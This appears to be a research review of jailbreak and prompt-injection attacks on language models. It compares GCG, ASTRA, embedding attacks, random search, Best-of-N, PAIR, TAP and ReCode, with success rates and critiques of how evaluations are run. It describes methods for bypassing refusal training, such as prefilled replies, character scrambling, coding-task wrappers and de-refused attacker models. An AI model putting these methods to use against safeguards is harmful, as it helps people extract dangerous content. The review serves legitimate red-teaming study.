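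The researchers favored the skip connections because of an experiment in which they changed one token in a successful prompt, recorded the activations on each path, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. Inserting the skip connection's activations raised the loss far more than inserting the module's, which suggests that a suffix affects the output mostly through the skip connections. Their full method also uses a direction in an intermediate layer, taken from a preliminary attack. It reached a 68% success rate on single requests and raised the success rate of universal suffixes from 27% to 60%.

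MAGIC, Li and colleagues' variant that uses the gradient to choose which positions to change, is weaker evidence that the gradient helps. It also changes several tokens at once, and I-GCG's method for doing that succeeded on only one fewer request out of 50 without the gradient-based rule for choosing positions.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* compares GCG, GCG with an estimated gradient, and a random baseline, but runs each attack for only 25 steps. The table gives success rates in percent on 320 HarmBench requests and 100 JailbreakBench requests.

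| Model | Requests | Random suffix, no search | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 5.9 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JailbreakBench | 1.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 | HarmBench | 8.1 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama 2 | JailbreakBench | 6.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The random baseline involved no search. The team drew one random suffix for each request and used it without measuring its loss or trying another. The paper notes in a footnote that this is not GCG with random candidates. The gap between 5.9% for random suffixes and 49.4% for GCG shows that optimizing the suffix helps, but the gradient, the search over candidates, or both could be responsible.

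In the last two columns, the estimated gradient worked about as well as the exact one, although it comes from a simple linear formula and is probably rough. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, where the attack changed embeddings directly, the cosine between the estimated and exact gradients was about 0.4, and they agreed on the sign of 61% to 65% of the components. Perhaps a rough gradient captures everything useful for choosing a shortlist, or perhaps the attack succeeds mostly because of the forward passes and the quality of the shortlist hardly matters. Testing a random shortlist with the same forward passes would have distinguished between these explanations.

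Search without gradients can succeed. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) report 100% success on Llama 2 and several other models with a random search guided by token probabilities. They also used a handwritten prompt template, so the search alone does not account for their result.

### A loss built on attention

*Attention* attributes GCG's poor result in its matched test to the output loss. It argues that the gradient of this loss is a poor guide to distant tokens, and introduces an attack called ASTRA that uses a different loss, which requires access to the model's internals.

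As a language model produces each new token, each of its many attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. These weights control how much each token contributes to the head's output. In a successful prompt injection, the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. ASTRA therefore searches for tokens that make the heads concentrate their weight on the attacker's instruction. The loss for one head is 1 minus the total weight it places on that instruction.

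A large model has more than a thousand heads, and most of them have little effect on the target word. The team used gradients to measure how much the word's log probability changes with each head's attention, averaged this over a set of ordinary prompts, and discarded the lowest 75% of heads. The loss weights the remaining heads in proportion to their effect. Suppose two heads remain, with weights of 3 and 1, and they give the attacker's instruction 20% and 60% of their attention. The total loss is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.8. Moving another 10 percentage points of the first head's attention to the instruction lowers the loss by 0.3, while the same shift in the second head lowers it by 0.1.

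ASTRA runs a GCG-style search on this loss for 350 steps, then runs ordinary GCG for 150 steps starting from the result. The team compared this with 500 steps of GCG alone, using the same starting tokens and 512 forward passes per step for both. The table shows success rates in percent on 40 examples against models defended by SecAlign.

| Model | Free tokens | GCG | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 12.5 | 20 |
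| Llama-3-8B | 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35 | 45 | 72.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 32.5 | 75 |
| Mistral-7B | 25 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 70 | 82.5 |

The largest gain was on Mistral with 20 tokens, where ASTRA succeeded on 30 of the 40 examples and GCG on 13, a difference far too big to attribute to chance. On Llama 3 with 20 tokens, ASTRA succeeded on eight and GCG on five, which is only weak evidence of an advantage. With 15 more tokens on Mistral, GCG succeeded almost as often as ASTRA did with 20, so an attacker with plenty of room in the prompt has less need for the attention loss.

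ASTRA also took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of forward passes, and the team had to leave out ten of its 50 examples because of hardware limits. A comparison at equal running time would have given GCG about twice as many steps.

The results on StruQ, the weaker defense, are less convincing. GCG succeeded on 28 of 40 examples with Mistral and 23 of 40 with Llama 3. The team then ran ASTRA on the failures and succeeded on 10 of the 12 for Mistral and 8 of the 17 for Llama 3. They did not give GCG a second run on these failures, even though their own matched test had shown that results depend heavily on the starting point.

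The attention loss may help less with jailbreaks than with prompt injections. In a prompt injection, two instructions compete, and the attacker gains by drawing the model's attention away from the user's. A jailbreak usually contains only one request, and the model has to attend to it to recognize it as harmful, so more attention to the request might even make a refusal more likely. For jailbreaks, *AttnGCG* (2024) had already added a term to GCG's usual loss to steer attention toward the suffix. According to *May I have your Attention?*, this brought only a marginal improvement, partly because the attack used only the last layer. In that paper's own comparison of ways to weight attention heads, using only the last layer worked less well than selecting heads by their effect.

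### The output gradient or the view inside

ASTRA still uses gradients to weight the attention heads and to propose swaps. Changing the loss helped considerably on a task where the output gradient had made no measurable difference. However, the team didn't try the attention loss with random candidates, so it is unclear whether gradients become useful again once the loss is better.

Wang and colleagues use white-box access to fine-tune a copy of the model until it no longer refuses, saving the weights at each stage. They attack the weakest saved version first, then use the resulting suffix as the starting point for attacking the next stronger one, and repeat this until they reach the original model. A random search chooses the suffix's tokens at every stage. They use gradients only to fine-tune the weights, which can change by small amounts, so the gradient's straight-line prediction is reliable.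 Wang and colleagues report success rates 20% to 30% higher than those of existing methods on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

The experiments suggest that attackers gain most from seeing and changing the model's internals, and that the raw gradient of the output loss adds little when they can test hundreds of swaps per step. An attacker with only a numerical loss could run the unguided search from the matched test, but couldn't measure attention or make weaker copies of the model. Still, Li, Guo and colleagues got large gains from the output gradient on Llama 2, though only after examining the model's layers to learn which part of the gradient to rely on.

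## Optimizing input vectors instead of words

Gradients predict token swaps poorly because each swap moves an embedding a long way. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can avoid swaps by optimizing the input vectors directly, since the model's layers can process a vector whether or not it belongs to a real token. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked open models this way in *Soft Prompt Threats*.

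### The update rule

The attack leaves the model's weights and the request unchanged and appends between one and 20 free vectors to the request's embeddings. Each vector is as long as a token's embedding, which is 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2. The loss is again the negative log probability of an agreeable opening. At each step, one forward and one backward pass give the slope of the loss for every number in the free vectors, and the attacker changes all of the numbers at once:

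new number = old number − α × sign(slope)

The sign is +1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one, and α is 0.001. Numbers with slopes of −3 and −0.01 therefore both rise by 0.001. Schwinn and colleagues tried four other update rules, including ordinary gradient descent, and found this one the most stable.

Each step makes tiny changes to many numbers. With 20 vectors on Llama 2, it changes 81,920. The predicted fall in the loss is α times the sum of the slopes' absolute values, so if these average 0.01, one step should lower the loss by about 0.8 and make the opening more than twice as likely. Unlike GCG's swaps, these changes are small enough that the attacker can take each step without testing alternatives.

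The search can also end at a vector that isn't any token's embedding. In the earlier example with one number per embedding, the loss was lowest at e = 1, which was token A's embedding. Without token A, an attacker limited to text would have had to keep the original token, but an attacker optimizing vectors could still have reached e = 1.

### Counting successes

Schwinn and colleagues ran the attack for 200 steps on each AdvBench request and generated a reply at every tenth step. Their cumulative success rate counts a request as a success if at least one of these replies contains no stock refusal phrase. A stricter measure checks only the reply from the first step at which the model produces the target opening. The table gives both rates as percentages for vectors tailored to one request.

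| Model | Measure | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | At least once | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | First affirmative reply | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| Vicuna | At least once | 99.4 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| Vicuna | First affirmative reply | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

The two measures differ so much on Llama 2 because the first allows about 20 tries. GCG's 56% for single requests on Llama 2 came from one reply per request, so 68.5% is a fairer comparison than 100%.

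The cumulative figures may also be too high because of how replies are scored. Schwinn and colleagues put the target opening after the vectors and let the model continue from there. Supplying the start of a reply is highly effective against refusal training on its own, as Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) note in *Training with Honeypots*. This should matter little for the stricter measure, since the model already produces the opening by itself at that point. But there is no cumulative rate for the opening alone, so it's unclear how much the vectors add.

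A toxicity classifier rated Llama 2's replies as much more toxic under attack than normally. It found no significant difference for Vicuna, despite the attack's near-perfect success rate. The classifier often misses harm that isn't explicit, so the attack may have worked better than these scores suggest.

The model first gave an affirmative reply after nine steps on average, which Schwinn and colleagues call four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text attacks. That is roughly correct if GCG uses its full budget of 256,000 loss evaluations, though it doesn't always need all of them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller gap for universal attacks. Its embedding attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and at most 50 backward passes.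 If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, GCG used about 3 to 14 times as much compute as the embedding attack.

### Unseen requests and fine-tuning

Vectors can also be universal. Schwinn and colleagues trained one set on 130 requests and tested it on the other 390. On Llama 2, at least one version from the training run worked on 98.5% to 100% of the new requests. The final version worked on 89.7% with a single vector and 66.9% with 20. Vectors from earlier in the run were more successful, so the search probably overfitted its target openings.

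They compared this with fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 conversations from a red-teaming dataset. The fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the same 390 requests. The vectors matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using less memory and no examples of harmful replies.

This was only one way of fine-tuning, and Che and colleagues' results favor fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning attacks took between one and 16 forward and backward passes. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much suppressed knowledge as the best of five text attacks.

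### Recovering unlearned facts

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Ordinary Llama 2 correctly answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books, while the unlearned version answered 3.6%. With optimized input vectors, the unlearned model gave the right answer at least once in 100 optimization steps on up to 25.5% of the questions. Also reading predictions from the model's intermediate layers raised this to 30.9%.

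Much of the recovery came from asking repeatedly. When the team drew 100 random replies per question at a high temperature, without optimized vectors, at least one reply was correct for 27.8% of the questions. The vectors did make correct replies more common, at 9.7% once the attack had triggered the target opening, compared with 3.6% under random sampling. On a second benchmark, which uses invented facts, the vectors raised the score for word overlap with the correct answers from below 0.3 to about 0.5.

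Che and colleagues used unlearning to test whether attacks on a model's internals can predict how well text attacks will work. They used eight methods to train Llama 3 to forget hazardous biology, saved eight versions from each method, and added one published model. Then they ran five text attacks and six attacks that altered embeddings, activations or weights. Where the embedding attack recovered more knowledge, the best text attack usually did too. The set of three attacks that predicted a model's worst result under text attacks with the smallest error combined the embedding attack with BEAST and PAIR, neither of which uses gradients.

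The 65 models provide less evidence than their number suggests, because versions saved from the same training run resemble each other. The correlation also weakened when Che and colleagues tried to predict private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. Only pruning the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text still clearly correlated with those attacks. In a separate jailbreak test on nine variants of Llama 3, they found no clear correlation between tampering and text attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

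### Stricter judges and random noise

In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reran Schwinn's attack and GCG on 520 AdvBench requests. They counted an attack as successful only if two model judges both found the reply harmful. They also tested their own attack, which optimizes the embeddings of the request itself and adds nothing after it. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided changing the request's embeddings because they feared it would degrade the replies. The new attack penalizes movement away from the original embeddings, and most replies stayed on topic. The table gives success rates in percent.

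| Model | Appended vectors, word list | Appended vectors, two judges | GCG, two judges | Request's own embeddings, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 69.8 | 46.2 | 29.0 | 78.7 |
| Llama 2 | 40.6 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.7 | 18.1 | 23.5 | 75.6 |

Appended vectors beat GCG on three of the four models, but by 10 to 17 points, far less than the difference in difficulty between the two search problems would suggest. On Llama 3.2, their success rate was 82.7% by the word list but 18.1% by the judges. Many replies that older studies counted as successful may also have been empty.

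The results in the last column depend heavily on repeated attempts. Li, Fung and colleagues attacked each failed request up to three more times, with a different target each time. They report the progress of these passes only by word list, and on that measure the first pass did worse than appended vectors on three of the four models. On Llama 2, for instance, it succeeded on 21.7% of requests, compared with 40.6% for appended vectors. The choice of target seems to matter as much for vectors as it does for tokens.

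Gradients may not be necessary once the attacker can change embeddings. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the request's embeddings, generated a reply, and repeated this with fresh noise until one attempt worked. Noise eventually succeeded on all 100 JailbreakBench requests on each of six open models. The average success rate was 81% for optimized vectors and 48% for requests with no attack.

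The results behind those averages vary widely between models. Two of the models complied with nearly every plain request, so their results are little help in judging the attack. On Llama 3.1, the hardest to jailbreak without an attack, 20 plain tries per request succeeded on 8% of requests, optimized vectors on 58% and noise on 100%. On the smallest model, noise reached 93% in 20 tries, slightly below the 95% for optimized vectors, and needed up to 160 tries for the rest. Some of the requests that succeeded only with noise were fairly mild, such as one for a bot that recommends investments. Even so, the Llama result is too large for repeated sampling to explain.

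Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, offer a possible explanation for why noise works. They took ten harmful requests to Llama 2 and gradually changed one number in each token's embedding. The model refused when the changes were small, and its replies were off-topic or gibberish when they were large. At intermediate sizes, it still interpreted the request correctly but often answered it. Dubey and colleagues also found that harmful replies were most common at an intermediate level of noise. An attacker can find that level by trial and error, without computing a gradient.

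### Tests on defended models

Circuit breaking is a defense that trains a model so that its internal representations diverge from their usual pattern when it starts to produce harmful content. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the defense and, among other tests, evaluated it against an embedding attack. The attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on a defended Mistral model and 9.6% of the time on a defended Llama 3.

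A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both figures to 100%. They switched to signed gradient descent, because the original attack was very sensitive to its step size, and started from a readable instruction instead of a row of identical letters. These changes raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. Generating 20 replies during each attack accounted for the remaining increase. They read 20 of the replies that the HarmBench classifier had counted as successful attacks and found that it was wrong about one, though other replies to the same request were real successes.

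The attack in the original test was evidently poorly tuned. But the improved attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't show whether the defense helped. A test that every model fails can't rank defenses, but it can expose an exaggerated claim of robustness, which is how Schwinn and Geisler recommend using it.

Simko and colleagues, who averaged the scores of four judges, obtained lower success rates. Vectors optimized to produce a harmful opening scored 72.0% on undefended Llama 3 and 51.8% on a version with circuit breakers. The paper describes embedding attacks as "worst-case stress tests", but a text attack scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, all except the one on the circuit-breaker model. Against a Qwen model trained to make harmful text less likely, the text attack scored 74.0% and the vectors 33.1%.

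The text attack used a second language model that learned from a judge's scores to write better prompts and could also supply the start of the reply, while the vectors were optimized only for a fixed opening. The samples also differed, with 205 requests for the text attack and 123 for the vectors. Still, gaps this large suggest that a richer input space can't make up for a poor optimization target.

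Judging whether replies are harmful is also difficult. Simko and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 replies meant to sound harmful but be useless, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 90.6% of them. Under an embedding attack, the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 scored 97.6% with one judge and 12.2% with another.

There is less evidence on latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely despite harmful changes to its internal activations. In Che and colleagues' unlearning tests, a model trained this way answered 32% of the biology questions correctly before any attack, 39% after the best text attack and 64% after the best tampering attack. The same unlearning method without latent adversarial training gave 26%, 34% and 57%, so the extra training had no visible protective effect. However, fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, so these figures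 are only weak evidence about optimized vectors.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI optimized input vectors to make its models give wrong answers to math problems, such as the correct product plus one. More reasoning before answering helped the models resist on nearly all tasks, but attacks with enough vectors still worked at every amount of reasoning tested. These results may not apply to jailbreaks, because answering math problems correctly under attack is a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

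### Worst case or realistic risk

Every text prompt is also a list of vectors, so the best list of vectors must lower the loss at least as far as the best text prompt of the same length. For this reason, embedding attacks might serve as an upper limit on what text attacks can do, as OpenAI's paper suggests. But the limit applies to the best vectors that exist, and a search may miss them, as it clearly did in Simko and colleagues' tests. A text attack may therefore still succeed when an embedding attack fails.

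A successful embedding attack may have no equivalent in text. When Li, Fung and colleagues rounded their optimized embeddings to the nearest tokens, they got back the original request, word for word. The changes that made the model comply were too small to alter which tokens were nearest. Such an attack therefore shows a developer that the model can still produce harmful content, but not that any prompt would make it do so.

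The attack is a real threat to open models, but it is mostly redundant because the attacker could fine-tune the model instead. Yuan and colleagues describe a case where changing embeddings might have an advantage over fine-tuning. An attacker adds code to a shared copy of a model that alters the embeddings of dangerous words as the model runs. The weights and the user's prompt stay the same, so a scan of either finds nothing. The attacker finds the alterations through a search that doesn't use gradients, and they worked on an average of 96.4% of harmful requests across six models. The people at risk are those who download the model from an untrustworthy source.

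### Adversarial images

Users cannot enter an optimized vector into a public chat interface, because the provider's software converts their text into tokens. But many interfaces accept images, and an attacker can change pixels by small amounts. A vision-language model converts an image into vectors and processes them alongside the text, so optimizing the pixels gives the attacker indirect control over some of the model's input vectors.

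Carlini and colleagues tried this in 2023, in the study where they found text optimizers too weak to test Vicuna. They adjusted pixels with gradients and got toxic text from every vision-language model they attacked. Some of those models were built on Vicuna, which supports their finding about text optimizers.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* reports that its defense made a vision-language model much more robust to optimized images. This result deserves some caution because the robustness the paper reported against embedding attacks fell sharply when Schwinn and Geisler tuned the attack better.

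An image is a practical threat to a commercial model only if the attacker can prepare it on another model, and such images have transferred poorly. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues reported in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that images optimized on one or several open models reliably jailbroke those models but rarely any others. Transfer partly succeeded only between nearly identical models, such as two versions from the same training run. Some of GCG's suffixes did work on commercial chatbots, even though suffixes are much harder to optimize than images.

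## Jailbreak search without gradients

An attacker who can't compute a target's gradients can prepare the attack on another model and hope that it transfers, or search on the target itself using whatever it returns. Random search needs the probability of at least one output token, so that the attacker can see whether a small change to the prompt helped. Best-of-N needs only replies and a judge that recognizes success, because it doesn't use failed attempts. PAIR and TAP also work from replies, but they add a second language model that uses each refusal to rewrite the request.

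### Random search on a single probability

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, place the harmful request in a handwritten template and add a 25-token suffix. At each step, they change a few neighboring tokens at a random position and keep the change only if it raises the log probability that the reply will begin with a chosen agreeable word. A run has up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts. For harder requests, they start from a suffix that worked on an easier one, as I-GCG does.

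Each step takes one forward pass, so 10,000 steps need about 4% as many loss evaluations as a full run of GCG. On one data-center GPU, 4,000 steps against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 21 minutes, and most requests needed fewer than 200 steps with a good starting suffix. But a fair comparison with GCG would have to use the same prompts and the same amount of computation.

A one-word target only loosely constrains the reply, so the template also specifies how the reply should continue. This was not enough when suffixes were as long as 60 tokens. The model often answered an unrelated request, and the success rate on Google's Gemma-7B was lower than at any other length tested.

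### Separating the template from the search

The table gives success rates in percent on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. A dash marks a combination missing from the comparison. R2D2 is a model that the HarmBench team trained to resist GCG.

| Model | Template only | Template and search | Search from an easier request's suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
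| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | – | 96 |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72 | – | 100 |
| R2D2, standard template | 8 | – | 12 |
| R2D2, template with a sample answer | 90 | 100 | – |

On the two Llama models, the template failed completely until the search found a suffix. It needed no suffix on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is unsurprising because Andriushchenko and colleagues had tuned its rules one by one on that model. On R2D2, whose training had covered requests followed by optimized suffixes, the search increased the number of successful requests by only two out of 50, while a different template increased it by 41. The standard template also failed completely on GPT-4o, and adding random search barely helped until the team wrote a new template.

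These comparisons always pair random search with a template, so the 100% success rate on Llama 3 doesn't show what random search can do alone. The choice of judge matters less here than in many studies. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, counted between 86% and 98% of the attacks on each of ten models as successful.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. This was usually enough, because the template could bring the target word into that list. Noise was a bigger obstacle. The same query returned different probabilities each time, even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the search could keep a change that had not helped.

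Anthropic's interface returned no probabilities, which ruled out random search on the Claude models. The team instead reused suffixes they had found on GPT-4. With one attempt per request and the same prompt layout, adding a suffix to the template raised the success rate from 2% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet, from 0% to 68% on Claude 3 Haiku and from 48% to 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The suffix made no real difference on Claude 2.0, because the template already succeeded 92% of the time. The attack never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, even with 100 attempts.

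However, Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of the model's reply, which made the search unnecessary. With the template and a prewritten opening, every request succeeded on every Claude model, though some needed up to 100 attempts. The success rate for Claude 2.1 is too high because GPT-4 gave the highest score to some replies that only copied the template's blanks.

A grey-box attack may also need more information than a commercial interface provides. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) replaces GCG's gradient shortlist with suggestions from a diffusion language model and uses the target's loss to choose among them. The resulting prompts are readable and harder for filters to catch. But the attacker must be able to get the probability that the target will begin its reply with a chosen opening, however unlikely, and a list of the top 20 tokens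 at each position may omit some of the tokens in that opening.

### Best-of-N

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the capitalization, letter order and characters of a request, sent it, and repeated this with new changes until a reply was harmful. They used 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every reply that the automated judge flagged. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they sent each request once without changes, they succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Claude and none to Gemini.

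Much of this success came from the first attempts. On Claude, 100 attempts were enough to succeed on 41% of the requests. On GPT-4o, a run of 100 attempts cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

Repetition alone can break some models, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2, so Hughes's team also sent the unaltered requests repeatedly. After 500 attempts on each of three commercial models, the altered versions had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the unaltered ones. But the alterations seldom produced a dependable jailbreak. When the team resubmitted a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time.

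The method also works on images. Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o by sending up to 7,200 pictures of each request in random fonts, colors and positions. Altered text succeeded 52% of the time on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, compared with 94% on an undefended Llama.

To predict the effect of more attempts, they fitted a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

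On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side was 0.89 after 100 attempts and 0.25 after 10,000. A curve through these two points has a b of about 0.28, so making ten times as many attempts cuts the left side nearly in half. The curve gives a success rate of 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000. When the team fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

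*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that it starts to rise exponentially once N is large, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the test sets. A plausible explanation is that requests differ in their chance of success per attempt. Easy requests succeed early and hard ones late, so the average over all of them can resemble a power law. But in a finite set, such as one of 159 requests, only the hardest few are eventually left, and the remaining failures then disappear exponentially, as they would for a single request. Predictions far beyond the tested range are therefore not very reliable.

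The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this variation can come only from randomness in the prompt or in the target and its defenses. If an attacker sends a fixed prompt to a model that always gives the same reply, the hundredth attempt produces the same result as the first.

### Rewriting the request after a refusal

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model is given a harmful goal and general advice on persuasion. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score, explains what to improve, and writes a new version. The target receives only the latest prompt. By default, PAIR runs 30 of these loops for up to three rounds each, so it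 calls the target at most 90 times.

On JailbreakBench's 100 requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna, averaging ten calls per success, and 48% of the time on GPT-4, averaging 24. It succeeded 4% of the time on Llama 2 and never on Claude 2. GCG succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna, although JailbreakBench had ranked GCG above PAIR on the same requests.

The two comparisons used different judges. The PAIR study used Llama Guard both to stop PAIR's search and to score the result. PAIR could therefore keep searching until Llama Guard wrongly passed an attack, while GCG's search didn't use Llama Guard at all. Measured against the majority vote of three experts, Llama Guard passed 7% of failed attacks and missed 47% of successful ones.

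*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which explores several rewrites at once. The attacker model writes four new versions of each current prompt, and an evaluator model removes any that have drifted from the original request. TAP sends the rest to the target and keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR corresponds to TAP with a single branch and no removals.

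On 50 AdvBench requests to GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded 84% of the time with an average of 22.5 target calls, and PAIR succeeded 44% of the time with 47.1. When Mehrotra and colleagues allowed TAP only one new version per prompt, its success rate fell to 48%, even though they ran the attack 40 times to compensate. When they instead stopped removing off-topic prompts, TAP succeeded 72% of the time and needed 55.4 calls. The drop from 84% to 72% is only six requests, so the clearer benefit of removing prompts is that TAP makes fewer target calls, though the evaluator has to read every prompt first.

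TAP succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG. The lack of a numerical signal may explain part of the gap. Llama 2 is also unusually resistant to rewritten prompts, as later tests of many more models confirmed.

### The same number of target calls

Published success rates for these methods were measured with budgets ranging from a few calls to 10,000. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks with the same limit of 100 target calls per request, using 200 HarmBench requests and five targets: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Every reply counted as a call, including refusals and replies from an attack's warm-up phase. Llama Guard 4 judged the replies, and an attack stopped at its first success.

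The table gives success rates in percent for six of the attacks. CodeAttack and DeepInception are sets of eight handwritten templates, each tried once. In ReNeLLM, an attacker model rewords the request and places it inside another task.

| Attack | Average, five models | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 90.7 | 89.0 | 83.5 | at most 8 |
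| Best-of-N | 81.3 | 54.5 | 71.0 | 42.5 |
| TAP | 70.3 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 40.3 |
| PAIR | 60.8 | 78.5 | 30.5 | 47.8 |
| DeepInception | 24.1 | 34.0 | 0.0 | at most 8 |

CodeAttack's eight templates beat every automated method in the study except ReNeLLM. The call count excludes the human work of writing the templates, and DeepInception's poor result shows that handwritten templates don't always work well.

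Best-of-N beat TAP and PAIR on average because of the gpt-oss models. On GPT-4o, both rewriting methods were far ahead of it. He and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss's uniform refusals hampered AutoDAN-Turbo, another attack that adjusts to the target's replies. The same may be true of TAP and PAIR, since an attacker model can't learn much from a refusal that never changes, whereas Best-of-N's random alterations don't depend on the refusal's wording.

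The ranking also changes with the number of calls. On the smaller Llama 3.1, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but trailed 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. The final gap is only nine requests, but the same reversal appeared on JailbreakBench. Averaged over the five models there, TAP led 16.4% to 9.2% after one call, the two were level at 59.6% after 30, and Best-of-N led 78.6% to 71.6% after 100. A judge that occasionally passes a failed attack would exaggerate the later gains, because each extra attempt adds another chance of a false pass.

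Some attacks also call an attacker model, and a count of target calls leaves those calls out. To succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench requests to the smaller Llama 3.1, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request but an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls but averaged only 7.1 attacker calls.

He and colleagues then built their own attack, ReCode, from the parts that had done well. A small model rewords the request once, and a program alters some of its characters and places it in a coding task. Within 20 calls, ReCode succeeded on 85% of JailbreakBench requests to GPT-5, using 7.2 calls on average. TAP reached 50%, CodeAttack 33%, ReNeLLM 31% and Best-of-N 7%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because GPT-4o was the judge and only its highest score counted, the requests were different, and the call limit was a fifth as high.

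The 85% success rate probably doesn't come from empty replies, because ReCode averaged 0.78 out of 1 on the StrongREJECT rubric across all 100 requests, including failures. Its success rate was lower on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 46%. Removing the coding task raised this to 57% and reduced the share of calls blocked by the provider's filter from 40% to 15%. As with R2D2, a format that worked well on other models lowered the success rate on this one.

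### Reasoning models as attackers

The attacker model in He and colleagues' main tests had only 7 billion parameters. Replacing it with another model of the same size raised PAIR's average on JailbreakBench from 54.4% to 62.6%, so a much stronger attacker could change the rankings considerably.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR, TAP and two other rewriting attacks. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success against a given target fell steeply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Four early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama 2, resisted much better than their scores predicted. The poor results of PAIR and TAP on Llama 2 therefore poorly predict how well they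 work on other models.

Many models refuse to write jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove these refusals. This requires access to the attacker's weights but not the target's, so open models make it easier to attack closed ones. *ATTCK-R* (2026) notes that researchers without a fine-tuned attacker depend on finding a model that happens to comply.

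Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as attackers. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with each of nine target models, trying to get answers to 70 harmful requests. The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings produced a response with the highest harm score. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and 61% to GPT-4o, but on only 3% to Claude 4 Sonnet.

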